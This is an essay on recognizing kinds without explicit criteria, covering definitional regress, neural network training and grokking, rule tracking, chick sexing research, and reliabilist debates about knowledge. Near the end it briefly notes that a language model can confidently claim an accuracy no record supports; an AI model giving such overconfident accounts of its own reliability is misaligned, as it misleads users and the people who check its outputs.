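# Recognition without explicit criteria and the tacit tracking of rules in trained systems

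## Recognizing things without a definition

A recognitional ability is a reliable capacity to tell that something is of a certain kind from how it appears, in suitable conditions. People have many such abilities. Most adults can find a friend's face in a crowded station, or tell which children in a playground are playing a game and which are fighting, but few can explain how they do it. A description of the friend's face would also fit dozens of strangers in the station. "Game" is similarly hard to define, because requiring a winner excludes skipping rope, while requiring only amusement includes watching television.

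People who recognize things without a definition lack, or at least do not use, an explicit criterion, which is a condition for belonging to a kind that the classifier states or consults when classifying. The philosophical question is what they have instead. This question is now practical too, because engineers build machines that sort pictures and sentences very accurately, although nobody has programmed into them what makes an item a member of its kind. Freeborn (2026) discusses both cases in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. A child who can sort unfamiliar pets into dogs and cats has picked up regularities that may be hard or impossible for the child to put into words, and Freeborn argues that a trained machine can do something similar. Freeborn calls the result understanding, in a deliberately thin sense of the word.

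People may well recognize some kinds of things by applying a definition too quickly to notice, but they cannot recognize every kind this way.

### Why definitions run out

The reason is a regress, which Locke already treated as obvious in the seventeenth century in *An essay concerning human understanding*. If every name could be defined, each definition would contain further names that also needed definitions, and "where at last should we stop?" Locke gives the example of a blind man who studied books about color and then announced that he understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. A definition of "rainbow", by contrast, works for someone who has never seen one but already knows the colors. Locke also argued that a definition spells a thing out in parts and a simple idea has no parts, but that argument, unlike the regress, depends on a theory of ideas that a reader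 may reject.

Locke was writing about what words mean. The same difficulty arises for someone who knows what all the words mean and simply wants to use a definition, and here the clearest example comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, takes the Fibonacci series, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. The series has what Pettit calls a key, a formula that fixes every member after the first two:

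$$x_n = x_{n-1} + x_{n-2}$$

Anyone with the formula can extend the series for as long as they like, or check that 34 belongs to it and 35 does not. But to use the formula, a person must already be able to recognize which two numbers precede a given one and what counts as summing them. Perhaps they can learn a definition of summing in terms of counting onward by ones, but then they have to recognize a case of counting onward by one. At some point they must just see, without a formula, that this is another case of the same thing. Pettit compares this to Lewis Carroll's puzzle about Achilles and the tortoise, whose moral is that nobody can be persuaded by a deductive argument unless they accept some rule of inference that is not among its premises.

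To classify something by an explicit criterion, a person has to judge whether it meets the criterion, and that judgment is itself an act of classification. If every classification needed its own explicit criterion, nobody could ever finish one. People do finish classifying things, so they do some of it without explicit criteria.

Circular definitions might seem to avoid the regress, a possibility Pettit mentions in a footnote and sets aside for convenience. For example, a line is roughly the shortest path between two points, and a point is where two lines cross. A circle does stop the regress, but it doesn't help someone who knows neither word. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) turned four English dictionaries into networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. They then looked for the smallest set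 of words from which a reader could learn all the others by look-up alone. Such a set must contain at least one word from every circle, because a reader who knows none of the words in a circle can't learn them from their definitions. The set came to 373 words for the smallest dictionary and about 1,400 for the largest, between 1 and 2 percent of the words in each case.

These counts are approximate. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) point out in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* that the earlier work used only the first definition of each word and ignored grammatical words such as "if". For the two larger dictionaries, the computation also stopped slightly short of a proven minimum. The main point still holds, because the number cannot be zero. Each dictionary also has a huge number of different minimal sets, which is more relevant to the circle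 objection. This means that no fixed list of words has to come first, although several hundred words have to come from somewhere other than the dictionary.

The regress leaves open whether "game" can be defined and whether some rule describes what the classifier is doing. Pettit allows that a property may be basic for ordinary speakers, meaning they have no definition of it, and still be definable by experts. A chemist can define gold, which a jeweler's customer only recognizes, though the chemist still has to read the instruments. Similarly, a dog that expects an outing when it hears the word "walk", whoever says it and in whatever accent, is responding to a definite pattern. In Pettit's terms, the key to that pattern is implemented in the dog's brain, but the dog does not apply it as a person applies the Fibonacci formula. How a key can be implemented without being written down anywhere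 is easier to see in a machine, where every number can be inspected, than in a dog.

### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Take Freeborn's example, a network that decides whether a small picture shows a cat. The picture is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so it reaches the network as a list of 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The list passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, and each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total on, replacing it with zero if it is negative. A unit that receives 0.2 and 0.9, with weights of 3 and −0.5 and a constant of zero, computes 0.6 − 0.45 and passes on 0.15. For a whole layer this reads

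$$x_j = \max(0,\; W_j\,x_{j-1} + b_j)$$

where $x_{j-1}$ is the list coming in, $W_j$ holds the layer's weights and $b_j$ its constants. The list going out, $x_j$, is the layer's activation vector: the numbers by which that layer encodes this particular picture. The last layer turns its input into a score for "cat".

The weights start out random, so the network's scores are useless at first. To train the network, engineers collect many pictures that people have already labeled. A training program runs some of these through the network, compares each score with the label, and adds up the errors. It then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the total error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this with more pictures many thousands of times. Language models learn in essentially the same way, except that the input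 is text and the correct answer is the next word.

No one enters a rule about cats at any point in this process, whereas in older "expert systems" someone did enter the rules. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that such a system looks up written rules in a store as it runs, and that a programmer with access to the store can read them. A neural network also has program code, but that code is for multiplying, adding and correcting, and it would be the same if the pictures were of tumors. Everything specific to cats is in the weights. The weights do not match up one to one with clauses of a rule, such as a clause about pointed ears, because the network spreads what it has learned across many weights, and each weight helps handle many different inputs.

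In one of Freeborn's own experiments, a network with 4,481 adjustable numbers learned to reproduce a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. Its training examples were some 262,000 separate points in space, each with a number to match, and none contained any information about holes. Yet the surface that Freeborn reconstructed from the trained network was a single closed sheet with exactly one hole. A separate procedure extracted the surface and counted the hole, so the network itself did not count anything. But it had correctly reproduced a property of the whole shape that was in none of its examples and that no single number inside it represents.

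### Memorizing and generalizing

A network that scores perfectly on its training examples may have memorized the answers without learning any pattern. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with addition on a seven-hour clock, where 5 + 4 comes to 2. If the training examples are just three sums, a lookup table that stores the three answers makes no errors on them, and neither does a mechanism that adds. But given a new sum, such as 2 + 4, the adding mechanism gives 6, while the table has no entry for it. Engineers therefore test whether a network generalizes by keeping some examples out of training and checking how well it does on them.

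Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, ran this test on a clock with 97 hours. They trained a small network on 1,882 of the 9,409 possible sums and kept the rest for testing. After 1,000 rounds of correction, the network got every training sum right and about 20 percent of the unseen ones. Its score on the unseen sums stayed roughly level for thousands more rounds, then climbed steeply and passed 99 percent at round 33,000. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It is not guaranteed. When Manir and Rupa trained the same design from five different random starting points, one run took 212,000 rounds to pass 99 percent and another had not done so after 400,000.

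Guessing among 97 answers would succeed about 1 percent of the time, so the 20 percent that Manir and Rupa describe as near chance is far above it. A likelier explanation is that their network adds its codes for the two numbers before doing anything else, so 5 + 8 and 8 + 5 become the same input. About a fifth of the unseen sums are training sums with the order swapped, and a network that had only memorized the training sums would get those right. Success on new examples is good evidence of generalizing only if memorizing the training examples isn't enough to get them right.

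What a generalizing network has gained over a lookup table can be put in terms of length. In the version Freeborn uses, a hypothesis $H$ captures a pattern in some data $D$ only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest description. In words, stating the hypothesis and then listing whatever it leaves unexplained must take less space than listing the data outright. A table for the 97-hour clock gets longer with every sum added to it, while the rule for adding stays the same length. (Pettit draws the line between a patterned set and a random one in much the same way.) The condition is necessary and no more than that, since a hypothesis can compress the training examples by means of some accident that they happen to share.

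Memorizing and generalizing can also occur together, and in language they have to. English speakers form "jumped" by a rule but remember "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) models this mathematically. Most of the training labels follow a rule, the rest are random, and the learner isn't told which are which. With enough spare capacity, a single learner can both recover the rule and store the exceptions. However, the settings that make a simple learner best at the rule can make it worse at recalling the exceptions. Deeper networks had much less of this trade-off in experiments with images.

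Large language models have too little storage to memorize all their training text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for a model with 8 billion weights, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Even allowing for how well ordinary text compresses, the model could not store most of that text word for word. When trained on real text, their models memorized until they reached capacity, then stored less about particular passages as they began to generalize.

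### Conforming, tracking and following

A network that has memorized the training sums and a network that adds agree equally well with the rule of addition on those sums. Three grades of agreement matter here. A system conforms to a rule when it gives the outputs the rule prescribes, whatever the cause. It tracks a rule when it gives those outputs because of an inner structure that responds to the pattern the rule describes, so the agreement holds across varied cases. It follows a rule when it tries to conform to something it takes as a standard and can treat its own responses as mistakes by that standard.

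Imagine a thermostat set to 18 degrees in a house where every January night is cold and every January day is mild. All month it conforms to the rule "heat the house at night", but it will leave the boiler off on the first warm night, because it responds to temperature and not to night. A strip of metal bends as the room cools and closes a switch. The thermostat therefore merely conforms to the rule about night, while in a very simple way it tracks the rule "heat the house below 18 degrees". We can only say whether a system tracks a rule once we have specified the rule. Budding makes this point with a network that sorts cats from dogs. Its answers may fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and dogs have floppy ones, but they may fit a rule about the shape of the pupils equally well.

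A pigeon can learn to peck for food at triangular doors. If it then pecks at triangular doors of new sizes and colors but leaves square ones alone, it tracks the rule "peck at triangles". Pettit remarks that a simple robot could do as much. If the pigeon pecks at a square door, it has made a mistake by the trainer's standard. It gets no food and may peck at squares less often afterwards, but that is only a change in its habits. The pigeon has no view of what it was supposed to do, so it has no standard of its own by which the peck could count as wrong.

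Suppose a pupil writes that 27 + 15 is 32. She checks by subtracting 15 from 32, gets 17, sees that she forgot to carry, and changes the answer to 42. Her first answer did not conform to the rule of addition, but she was still following the rule, because following a rule means trying to conform to it, and trying can fail. A thermostat also makes corrections, but to the room's temperature rather than to its own performance. The pupil need not have the rule in mind at every step. She does most of her sums from habit, and Pettit compares this to a cowboy who lets the cattle find their own way and rides behind, ready to step in if one strays. She is still in control as long as an odd-looking result would make her stop and check. More broadly, Pettit wants to explain how creatures that only track patterns could come to follow rules, and his explanation relies on acting together and on teaching.

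The same scheme applies to the adding network. At round 1,000, it conforms to the rule of addition on the sums it was trained on and on few others. By round 33,000, it conforms on almost all sums. Stored answers could not explain this, so it is strong evidence that the network tracks the rule. It is not proof, because tracking depends on what happens inside the network. The philosopher Martin Davies has proposed conditions for deciding when an inner structure counts as tracking a rule. As for following the rule, the training program, not the network, corrects mistakes during training. Once the program stops, wrong sums go uncorrected, and nothing in the network marks them as mistakes.

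## Reliable recognition and whether it is knowledge

Someone who picks out a friend in a crowded station normally knows that the friend is there, but it is harder to explain why this is knowledge. On the traditional account, a true belief is knowledge only if the believer has good reasons for it, and a person who can't say what is familiar about the face has little to offer as a reason. Reliabilists hold instead that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can defend it. The philosopher Alan Millar, by contrast, treats recognition as itself a way of knowing, which needs no further support from reasons.

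### Millar on recognizing a thing

Millar (2024), in *Recognitional Abilities and Knowing What One Sees*, understands recognitional abilities in much the way already introduced, and ties each one to a particular sense. Someone with a visual ability to recognize lemons can tell by looking at a lemon that it is one. The look belongs to the lemon and anyone can see it, though doing so may take training. As a student, Millar learned to distinguish some sixty varieties of potato by the look of the growing plants, but later lost the ability.

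Recognizing something takes more than telling it apart from other things. Millar (2000), in *The Scope of Perceptual Knowledge*, discusses pigeons trained to peck for food only when a slide shows a tree. These pigeons can tell the slides apart, but believing that a slide shows a tree would require some understanding of what such slides are, and nothing in the pigeons' behavior calls for crediting them with that. A person who recognizes an apple also responds to how it looks, but the response is a belief that this is an apple, which requires the concept of an apple. The person doesn't need a concept of how apples look, or any belief about how this one looks, so recognition can depend on appearance without being inferred from it.

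Recognizing apples by a certain look works only if most things with that look are apples, though most apples need not have it. Byrne (2021), in the review *Knowing By Perceiving, by Alan Millar*, imagines a novice birdwatcher who can recognize a robin only in its most typical pose. On Millar's account, the novice has the ability to recognize robins, although an ornithologist can use it in many more situations.

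Recognizing something by sight also requires favorable surroundings, though the person doesn't have to know that they are favorable. If the local shops sold soap carved and colored to look exactly like lemons, nobody could tell by looking that a real lemon was a lemon. Millar says an ordinary shopper doesn't first have to establish that there is no such soap around, and Byrne explains why with a regress much like the one that defeats definitions. Checking for fakes would take more acts of recognition, and each of those would have its own possible fakes to rule out.

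Millar's most unusual claim is that people exercise an ability only when they succeed. On this view, a shopper who mistakes soap for a lemon has not exercised the ability to recognize lemons, even badly. Roessler follows Millar in *Perception, knowledge, and reflection*, describing someone who mistakes a stranger for David Cameron as trying and failing to exercise the ability to recognize Cameron.

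Sport seems to provide counterexamples, since skilled darts players often miss the narrow ring around the bullseye and are surely using the same skill when they miss. Millar (2016), in *Abilities, Competences, and Fallibility*, replies that such players have a success-rate ability, an ability to hit the ring a certain proportion of the time. Phillips (2019), in a review also titled *Knowing by Perceiving*, gives the example of Roger Federer, who exercises his ability to serve aces at a high rate even on a point when his opponent returns the ball. Millar denies that recognitional abilities are success-rate abilities. Millar (2009), in *What is it that Cognitive Abilities are Abilities to Do?*, writes that exercising a recognitional ability is "nothing less than acquiring knowledge". Phillips notes that a person can know something in this way without having any reason to believe it.

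An accuracy score measures a success rate, so on this view it is only evidence of a recognitional ability. In Millar's example, which Byrne quotes, an apprentice gardener correctly calls a rose a rose but would have called a peony a rose too. In a garden with no peonies, the apprentice might score perfectly on roses without having learned to recognize them.

Critics suspect that this explains very little. Saying that people know a bird is a chaffinch because they exercised an ability to know chaffinches by sight sounds like saying that a drug sends people to sleep because it has the power to do so. Millar replies, as Roessler reports, that the ability has a structure, because it involves responding to the bird's shape, its size and the way it moves. *Perceptual capacities, discrimination, and the senses* (Hornett, 2021) also defends such explanations, on the grounds that they locate the source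 of success or failure in the person and not in the circumstances. Someone with color vision who is shut in a black-and-white room and someone who lacks color vision both fail to see red, but only the first could see it outside the room.

Byrne is only partly satisfied with Millar's account. A trainee pilot can land a plane by a fluke, so saying that an experienced pilot landed safely thanks to an ability is informative. On Millar's account, however, nobody ever recognizes a robin by a fluke, so "she recognized it" and "she exercised her ability to recognize it" state the same fact. Byrne suggests that the apprentice gardener lacks only an ability to judge correctly which flowers are roses. Correct judgments can be flukes, so this ability can explain something, and the verdict on the apprentice stays the same. The suggestion also brings Millar's view much closer to reliabilism. Byrne's version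 seems better to me, but both versions leave open which features of the chaffinch the birdwatcher responds to. That question requires experiments, and psychologists have answered much of it for one famous skill.

### What chick sexers look at

Hatcheries that supply egg farms want to get rid of male chicks at once, but the visible differences between the sexes take weeks to develop. Professional sexers can tell males from females on the first day. Philosophers like this example because of a story that Robert Brandom passes on in "Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism" (1998). In the story, sexers don't know how they do it. They all believe that they go by sight, but researchers have found that they go by smell.

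*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports a more ordinary basis for chick sexing, a visible difference in shape. The two psychologists first watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. Carlson opened each chick's vent with thumbs and forefinger and looked for about half a second, under magnification and a 200-watt bulb, at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead. Biederman had puzzled over published photographs of these parts for almost twenty years without seeing any difference between males and females. They asked Carlson to circle the critical area in each photograph. Comparing the circled areas, they noticed that the male beads bulged outward and the female ones were flat or hollow. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

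They then tested whether this difference was enough to tell the sexes apart. They showed 18 photographs, nine of each sex, to 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. The photographs came from articles published in 1940 and 1941 to illustrate rare and difficult types. After a first attempt without feedback, half of the participants read a sheet for about a minute. From it they learned where to find the bead, and that male beads look round like a ball or a watermelon while female ones look pointed or flattish. They then judged the same pictures in a new order. Five professionals, averaging 24 years' experience, also judged the pictures.

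| | Every picture counted equally | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

Participants who took the test twice without the sheet fell from 59 to 54 percent, so practice does not explain the improvement. The instructed novices also made the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' scores rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 after it, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Biederman and Shiffrar split the professionals at random into two parts, the correlation between them was only 0.57.

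The sheet captures a large part of what chick sexers see, though probably not all of it. Someone who has spent a minute reading it still has to learn to hold and open the chick. The professionals reported accuracies above 99 percent on live birds, at about 960 birds an hour. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that sexers do so much better on live birds than on photographs partly because they can vary the pressure of their fingers and watch the bead change shape. One of the photographs also made a hollow bead look rounded, and all five professionals got it wrong.

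None of this supports the idea that the professionals rely on smell. They never misjudged the most common types in photographs, which have no smell. The experiment did not test for smell directly, and smell could still explain some of the gap between photographs and live chicks, but nothing in the interviews suggests that it does.

The claim that sexers have no idea how they do it is also exaggerated. The professionals knew they were looking at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but they had no rule that covered every case. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, which consisted of sexing live birds while an expert checked the results. They also talked of matching each bird to one of many "types". One sexer said there were 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were more than a thousand. They reached 95 percent accuracy in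 two or three months and spent the next few years learning mostly rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers probably do match remembered examples in those rare cases, where the shape of the bead doesn't help.

### Cues hidden from introspection

Some sexers report cases that fit the legend better. Horsey, in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Birdwatchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look by which they identify a bird when it is too distant or too briefly seen to make out its separate features. Horsey argues that people who seem to take in the whole at once are in fact using particular cues, but cannot observe themselves doing it.

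The main evidence comes from reading. Practiced readers feel that they recognize whole words at a glance. Horsey describes experiments by the psychologist Guy Van Orden in which participants saw a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then a word. When the word was "rows", they often mistakenly said yes. "Rows" looks different from "rose" but sounds the same, so the readers must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing it. If they had been matching the look of the whole word, they would have had no special reason to make this mistake.

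Horsey also tells of birdwatchers who spotted a distant wading bird with a jizz that none of them recognized. When the bird came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. Horsey offers this as a warning about trusting jizz, but it also supports the argument about cues, since removing one part was enough to change the overall impression.

The reading experiments show that an impression of wholeness can be wrong, but they don't establish Horsey's conclusion that all such recognition works through discrete cues. Letters are convenient to test because an experimenter can swap them one at a time, and a bird's outline may not divide so neatly. Horsey also suggests that people check their cues one by one in a fixed order and stop when only one category is left, as a rabbit might when deciding whether a bird overhead is a predator. The reading experiments don't test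 this hypothesis about how cues are combined.

Still, the evidence removes most of the mystery from chick sexing. In Horsey's view, it differs from recognizing chairs and tigers mainly in being harder to learn. People notice the useful features of a tiger without help, but someone has to direct their attention to the bead. Using a cue is also different from having an explicit criterion. A novice with the instruction sheet checks every picture for a stated condition, roundness, while a professional may respond to the same roundness without consulting anything.

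### Brandom's pottery expert

According to what Brandom calls the founding insight of reliabilism, a true belief from a reliable source is at least sometimes knowledge, even though the believer can't justify it. Chick sexers are a poor example because, although they may be unable to explain how they tell, their record gives them an excellent reason to trust themselves. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each error. At 99 percent accuracy a sexer earned 64 cents per hundred birds, and at 95 percent the sexer owed the hatchery 80 cents. People paid on those terms know how accurate they are. A sexer who is asked why a chick is male can justify the belief without mentioning any feature of the chick, by answering, "It strikes me as male, and I'm almost always right."

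Brandom therefore needs an example of someone who is reliable but does not believe that she is. He imagines an expert on Central American pottery who has gradually learned to tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by eye. She finds herself believing that a piece is Toltec, but she distrusts such beliefs and never publishes until she has run microscopic and chemical tests. Her colleagues have compared her first impressions with the test results over the years and know that the impressions are nearly always right. Brandom thinks that when a test confirms an impression, the colleagues can reasonably say that she already knew. She could not have cited her reliability to justify her belief, because she did not think she was reliable.

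A reliabilist will welcome the example, because if the expert knows, then reliability alone can be enough for knowledge. Not everyone accepts that verdict. In 1980, Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against his having such a power. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. Many people feel that he doesn't know this, because from his own point of view the belief is no better than a hunch. The pottery expert may seem different because she has handled thousands of fragments and her colleagues can vouch for her. A strict reliabilist has to say that neither fact matters as long as the process is reliable, and that Norman knows too.

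Real people with blindsight are similar in some ways. They have a large blind spot because of damage to the primary visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. As Declan Smithies explains in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* (2019), many of them have no experience of a shape shown in the blind spot. But if an experimenter makes them guess what it is, some are right far more often than chance. They think they are only guessing, so they have no belief that could count as knowledge. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a patient who has learned to prompt such guesses, so that the answers come to mind. Brandom borrows Block's term, super-blindsight, for any case in which people find themselves with true and reliably formed beliefs that they cannot justify.

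Super-blindsight seems strange, and Brandom argues, as part of his case against reliabilism, that it must be rare. A reliabilist can reply that its strangeness is irrelevant. The sexer who saw "nothing there" and knew that the chick was a cockerel was close to having super-blindsight about that chick, and the hatchery had good reason to accept the verdict.

### Whether all knowledge could be like this

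Even if the pottery expert does know, it doesn't follow that reliability could replace reasons everywhere. Brandom asks us to imagine a community whose members often hold true, reliably formed beliefs but can never offer a reason for any of them. He doubts that these would be beliefs at all, because part of what makes something a belief is that it can serve as a reason for other beliefs and stand in need of reasons itself. A community whose members form beliefs only when they think they can justify them raises no such difficulty. Brandom concludes that cases of knowledge without reasons are "in principle exceptional", meaning that they can occur among people who give and ask for reasons, but not all knowledge could be like this.

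Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, finds a gap in this argument. Even if almost every belief must come with some reason, the reason may be a bad one. Zalabardo imagines believing, correctly, that the liquid in a neighbor's glass is water, on the ground that the neighbor never drinks alcohol, when in fact she drinks heavily and this is her first glass of water in years. This reason is false, so it can't turn the belief into knowledge. In another example the reason is true, but the believer got it from tea leaves. To turn a belief into knowledge, reasons must be true, support the belief, and be well founded themselves. Brandom's imagined community shows at most that beliefs with no reasons at all are exceptional, and any number of reliably formed beliefs could still rest on reasons that fail one of these tests.

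The legend of the chick sexers illustrates how a reliable belief can come with a mistaken reason. In Brandom's telling, the sexers would say that a chick looks male, but they are actually going by smell. If Horsey is right that people recognize everyday things by cues they can't observe themselves using, then many true and reliable beliefs may come with a mistaken account of their basis. Zalabardo does not show that such cases are common, but Horsey's evidence gives some grounds for thinking so, and Brandom's claim that they must be exceptional is therefore not secure.

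### Barn facades and the reference class

Brandom's other objection, to the idea of reliability itself, adapts an example that Alvin Goldman, the leading reliabilist, had made famous. A man looks at a barn in good light and correctly believes that it is a barn. But he is in a county with 999 barn facades, flat fronts that look just like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn there. Goldman expected people to agree that the man doesn't know it is a barn, because his way of identifying barns is unreliable in that county. Brandom adds that the other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, so the man is highly reliable within the state. Across the whole country, facades outnumber real barns and he is unreliable again, but in the world as a whole real barns outnumber facades and he is reliable. A probability depends on a reference class, the set of cases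 over which one counts, and Brandom argues that nothing in the facts makes the county, the state or the country the right one.

The same difficulty affects Millar's requirement of a favorable environment, since the man's surroundings are unfavorable or favorable depending on how far they extend.

Zalabardo replies that there is no need to choose a boundary. All the facades in the world count, but each counts only as much as the man is likely to find himself in front of it. Write $B$ for "there is a barn in front of him", $F$ for "there is a facade in front of him" and $\text{Bel}$ for "he believes there is a barn". His chance of believing in a barn when there is none is

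$$P(\text{Bel}\mid \text{not-}B) = P(\text{Bel}\mid F)\,P(F\mid \text{not-}B) + P(\text{Bel}\mid \text{neither})\,P(\text{not-}F\mid \text{not-}B)$$

where "neither" means that he faces neither a barn nor a facade. Zalabardo's test for knowledge of this kind is the tracking ratio, which compares how likely the man is to hold the belief if it is true with how likely he is to hold it if it is false:

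$$\frac{P(\text{Bel}\mid B)}{P(\text{Bel}\mid \text{not-}B)}$$

Suppose the man always believes he is facing a barn when he faces a barn or a facade, and mistakenly believes it one time in a thousand when he faces anything else. If there is a one in two chance that he is facing a facade when he isn't facing a barn, the ratio is about 2. If that chance is one in a thousand, the ratio is about 500. Distant facades hardly change these figures, because he is unlikely to stand in front of them. Zalabardo concludes that the 999 nearby facades keep the man's belief from being knowledge whatever the rest of the country looks like.

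This improves on drawing county lines, but the conclusion depends on how the man spends his time. If he is mostly in places without barns, such as kitchens and empty fields, he will seldom face a facade even in that county, and the ratio may be high. Zalabardo holds that the laws of nature determine the probabilities, but nobody can work them out from the laws, and two people who describe the man's habits differently will arrive at different ratios.

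The problem of choosing a reference class arises in chick sexing as well as in imaginary counties. The professionals' accuracy on photographs was 72 percent when every photograph counted equally and 84 percent when the common types counted for more. They reported more than 99 percent accuracy on live birds. A hatchery manager could easily choose among these figures, because the manager cares about the chicks that will arrive on the trays. That choice fits Zalabardo's idea of weighting cases by how likely they are to come up, but it also fits Brandom's view that the right reference class depends on what someone wants to rely on the ability for.

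### Indicators and believers

Brandom relies most on the simpler observation that a thing can respond reliably without believing anything. A thermometer responds reliably to temperature, and a parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. According to Brandom, these responses aren't beliefs because they play no role in reasoning. Someone who says that a thing is red is committed to its being colored, has to withdraw any claim that it is green, and may have to answer a challenge. For the parrot, the squawk has no such connections. If reasons are needed to make something a belief, a theory of knowledge can't leave them out, however reliable the process.

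Zalabardo does not answer this argument in the same article, but says he has answered it elsewhere with an account of belief that doesn't rely on giving reasons. A more modest reply is that being a believer is separate from having a reason for a particular belief. A reliabilist can agree that the parrot has no beliefs, and that believers need some ability to reason, and still hold that reliability turns a given true belief into knowledge. Millar's view is similar, in that the pigeon falls short of knowledge because it has no concept of a tree, but a person with the concept can know a tree by sight without having a reason.

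### Classifiers, language models and their users

A hatchery could train a neural network on photographs of chicks, with labels taken from dissection, and find that it classifies 98 percent of new photographs correctly. Such a network is a reliable indicator. Its output is a number that goes to a sorting gate, and it draws no further conclusions from "male" and does not revise the verdict when other evidence counts against it. By both Brandom's and Millar's standards, it has no belief about the chick and therefore no knowledge. A reliabilist should agree, since reliabilism is a theory about which true beliefs are knowledge. The network is much more like Millar's pigeon than like the sexer.

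The 98 percent figure also depends on a reference class, photographs like the ones in the test. A different camera or another breed of chicken might lower it, just as more facades would make the man worse at identifying barns. We also can't tell from the score alone what the network responds to. Sexers traditionally put females in the tray on their right, so if someone took the photographs after sorting, the network might have learned to recognize the tray.

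The hatchery manager, however, can come to know something with the network's help. Millar discusses what Byrne's review calls knowledge from a perceived indicator, as when a walker knows from marks on a path that deer have passed. On one view, the walker must also know a generalization connecting such marks with deer. Millar thinks the ability to read the marks usually comes first and the generalization is an extra. This is plausible for people who grew up among deer, but less so for a manager on the first day with a new machine, who has had no chance to learn how reliable its readings are. That manager needs the test results, or the word of someone who has seen them.

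Language models are harder to classify. A model can call a chick male, cite the rounded bead, infer that the chick will never lay eggs, and withdraw both statements when a user points out that the photograph was misleading. Its sentences therefore play a role in inferences, unlike a parrot's squawk. Whether that amounts to belief depends on what else Brandom's standard requires. If the standard requires only that statements connect in the right ways, a model meets it to the extent that its answers stay consistent when premises change. If a believer must also take responsibility for what it says, producing the right sentences is not enough. Brandom's account of knowledge suggests the second reading, because calling someone a knower partly means treating that person as committed to a claim and entitled to it.

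Neither reading makes a model's reports about its own reliability trustworthy. The pottery expert was reliable but did not believe it. A language model can do the opposite and confidently claim an accuracy that no record supports. Users have to check such a claim like any other output.

For a similar reason, Hila (2025) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that users who can't judge the grounds of a claim themselves have a duty to assess how reliable its source is. Hila distinguishes the reliable transmission of truths, which language models can achieve, from reflective knowledge, which involves understanding why a claim is true. Users can't tell a good model from a bad one without evidence of its record on questions like the one at hand. A high score in arithmetic, for example, is little evidence that a model can sex chicks. A strict reliabilist could object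 that the duty is too demanding, since a user who believes a reliable model may acquire knowledge without assessing anything. That may be true of a single user who happens to consult a good model, but the user would still need evidence to know that the model was good.

Brandom's point about local and global cases applies more strongly here than to knowledge in general. One user can safely trust a model without checking it, as long as other people are checking. If nobody checked, nobody would notice when it stopped being reliable. The pottery expert's colleagues could vouch for her only because chemical tests gave them an independent answer to compare with hers. In hatcheries, dissection provided that independent answer. When sexers disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. Biederman and Shiffrar mention that sexers could also call a doubtful chick male, which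 would hide any mistake.

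## Resemblance as a basis for classification

Chick sexers describe matching a bird to one of many types they have seen before, which suggests how people might classify things without a definition. Someone who knows enough games could call a new activity a game because it resembles them. Psychologists have expressed this idea in mathematical models. But any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so anyone explaining classification by resemblance has to specify which respects count, and how much.

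### Family resemblance

In section 66 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what board games, card games, ball games and other games all have in common, and tells the reader to look instead of assuming that they must share something. He says the reader will find "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing", a phrase that Manser quotes in *Games and Family Resemblances*. In section 67 Wittgenstein calls these similarities family resemblances, because resemblances in build, eye color, gait and temperament overlap in much the same way among members of a family.

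The members of a group can all resemble one another without there being a feature that they all share. Nelson Goodman gives an example in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). One disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Any two of the discs have a color in common, but no color is on all three.

On Manser's reading, Wittgenstein denies that games have common features "in virtue of which" we call them all games. He does not deny that they have anything in common, since all games are activities. His claim is partly about how people use the word, and it could survive the discovery of a definition. Bernard Suits later proposed that playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If Suits is right, games do share a defining feature, but children who don't know his definition still call the right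 things games.

The comparison with families is imperfect. People belong to a family by birth or adoption, and a son who looks like none of his relatives is still one of them. In *Family Resemblance*, McGinn wants to drop the idea as misconceived, but does not dispute that games are united only by various similarities. A more serious problem is that overlapping similarities have no obvious stopping point. War resembles chess, and a lawsuit resembles both, but neither war nor a lawsuit is a game, so something more than a lack of resemblance must exclude them.

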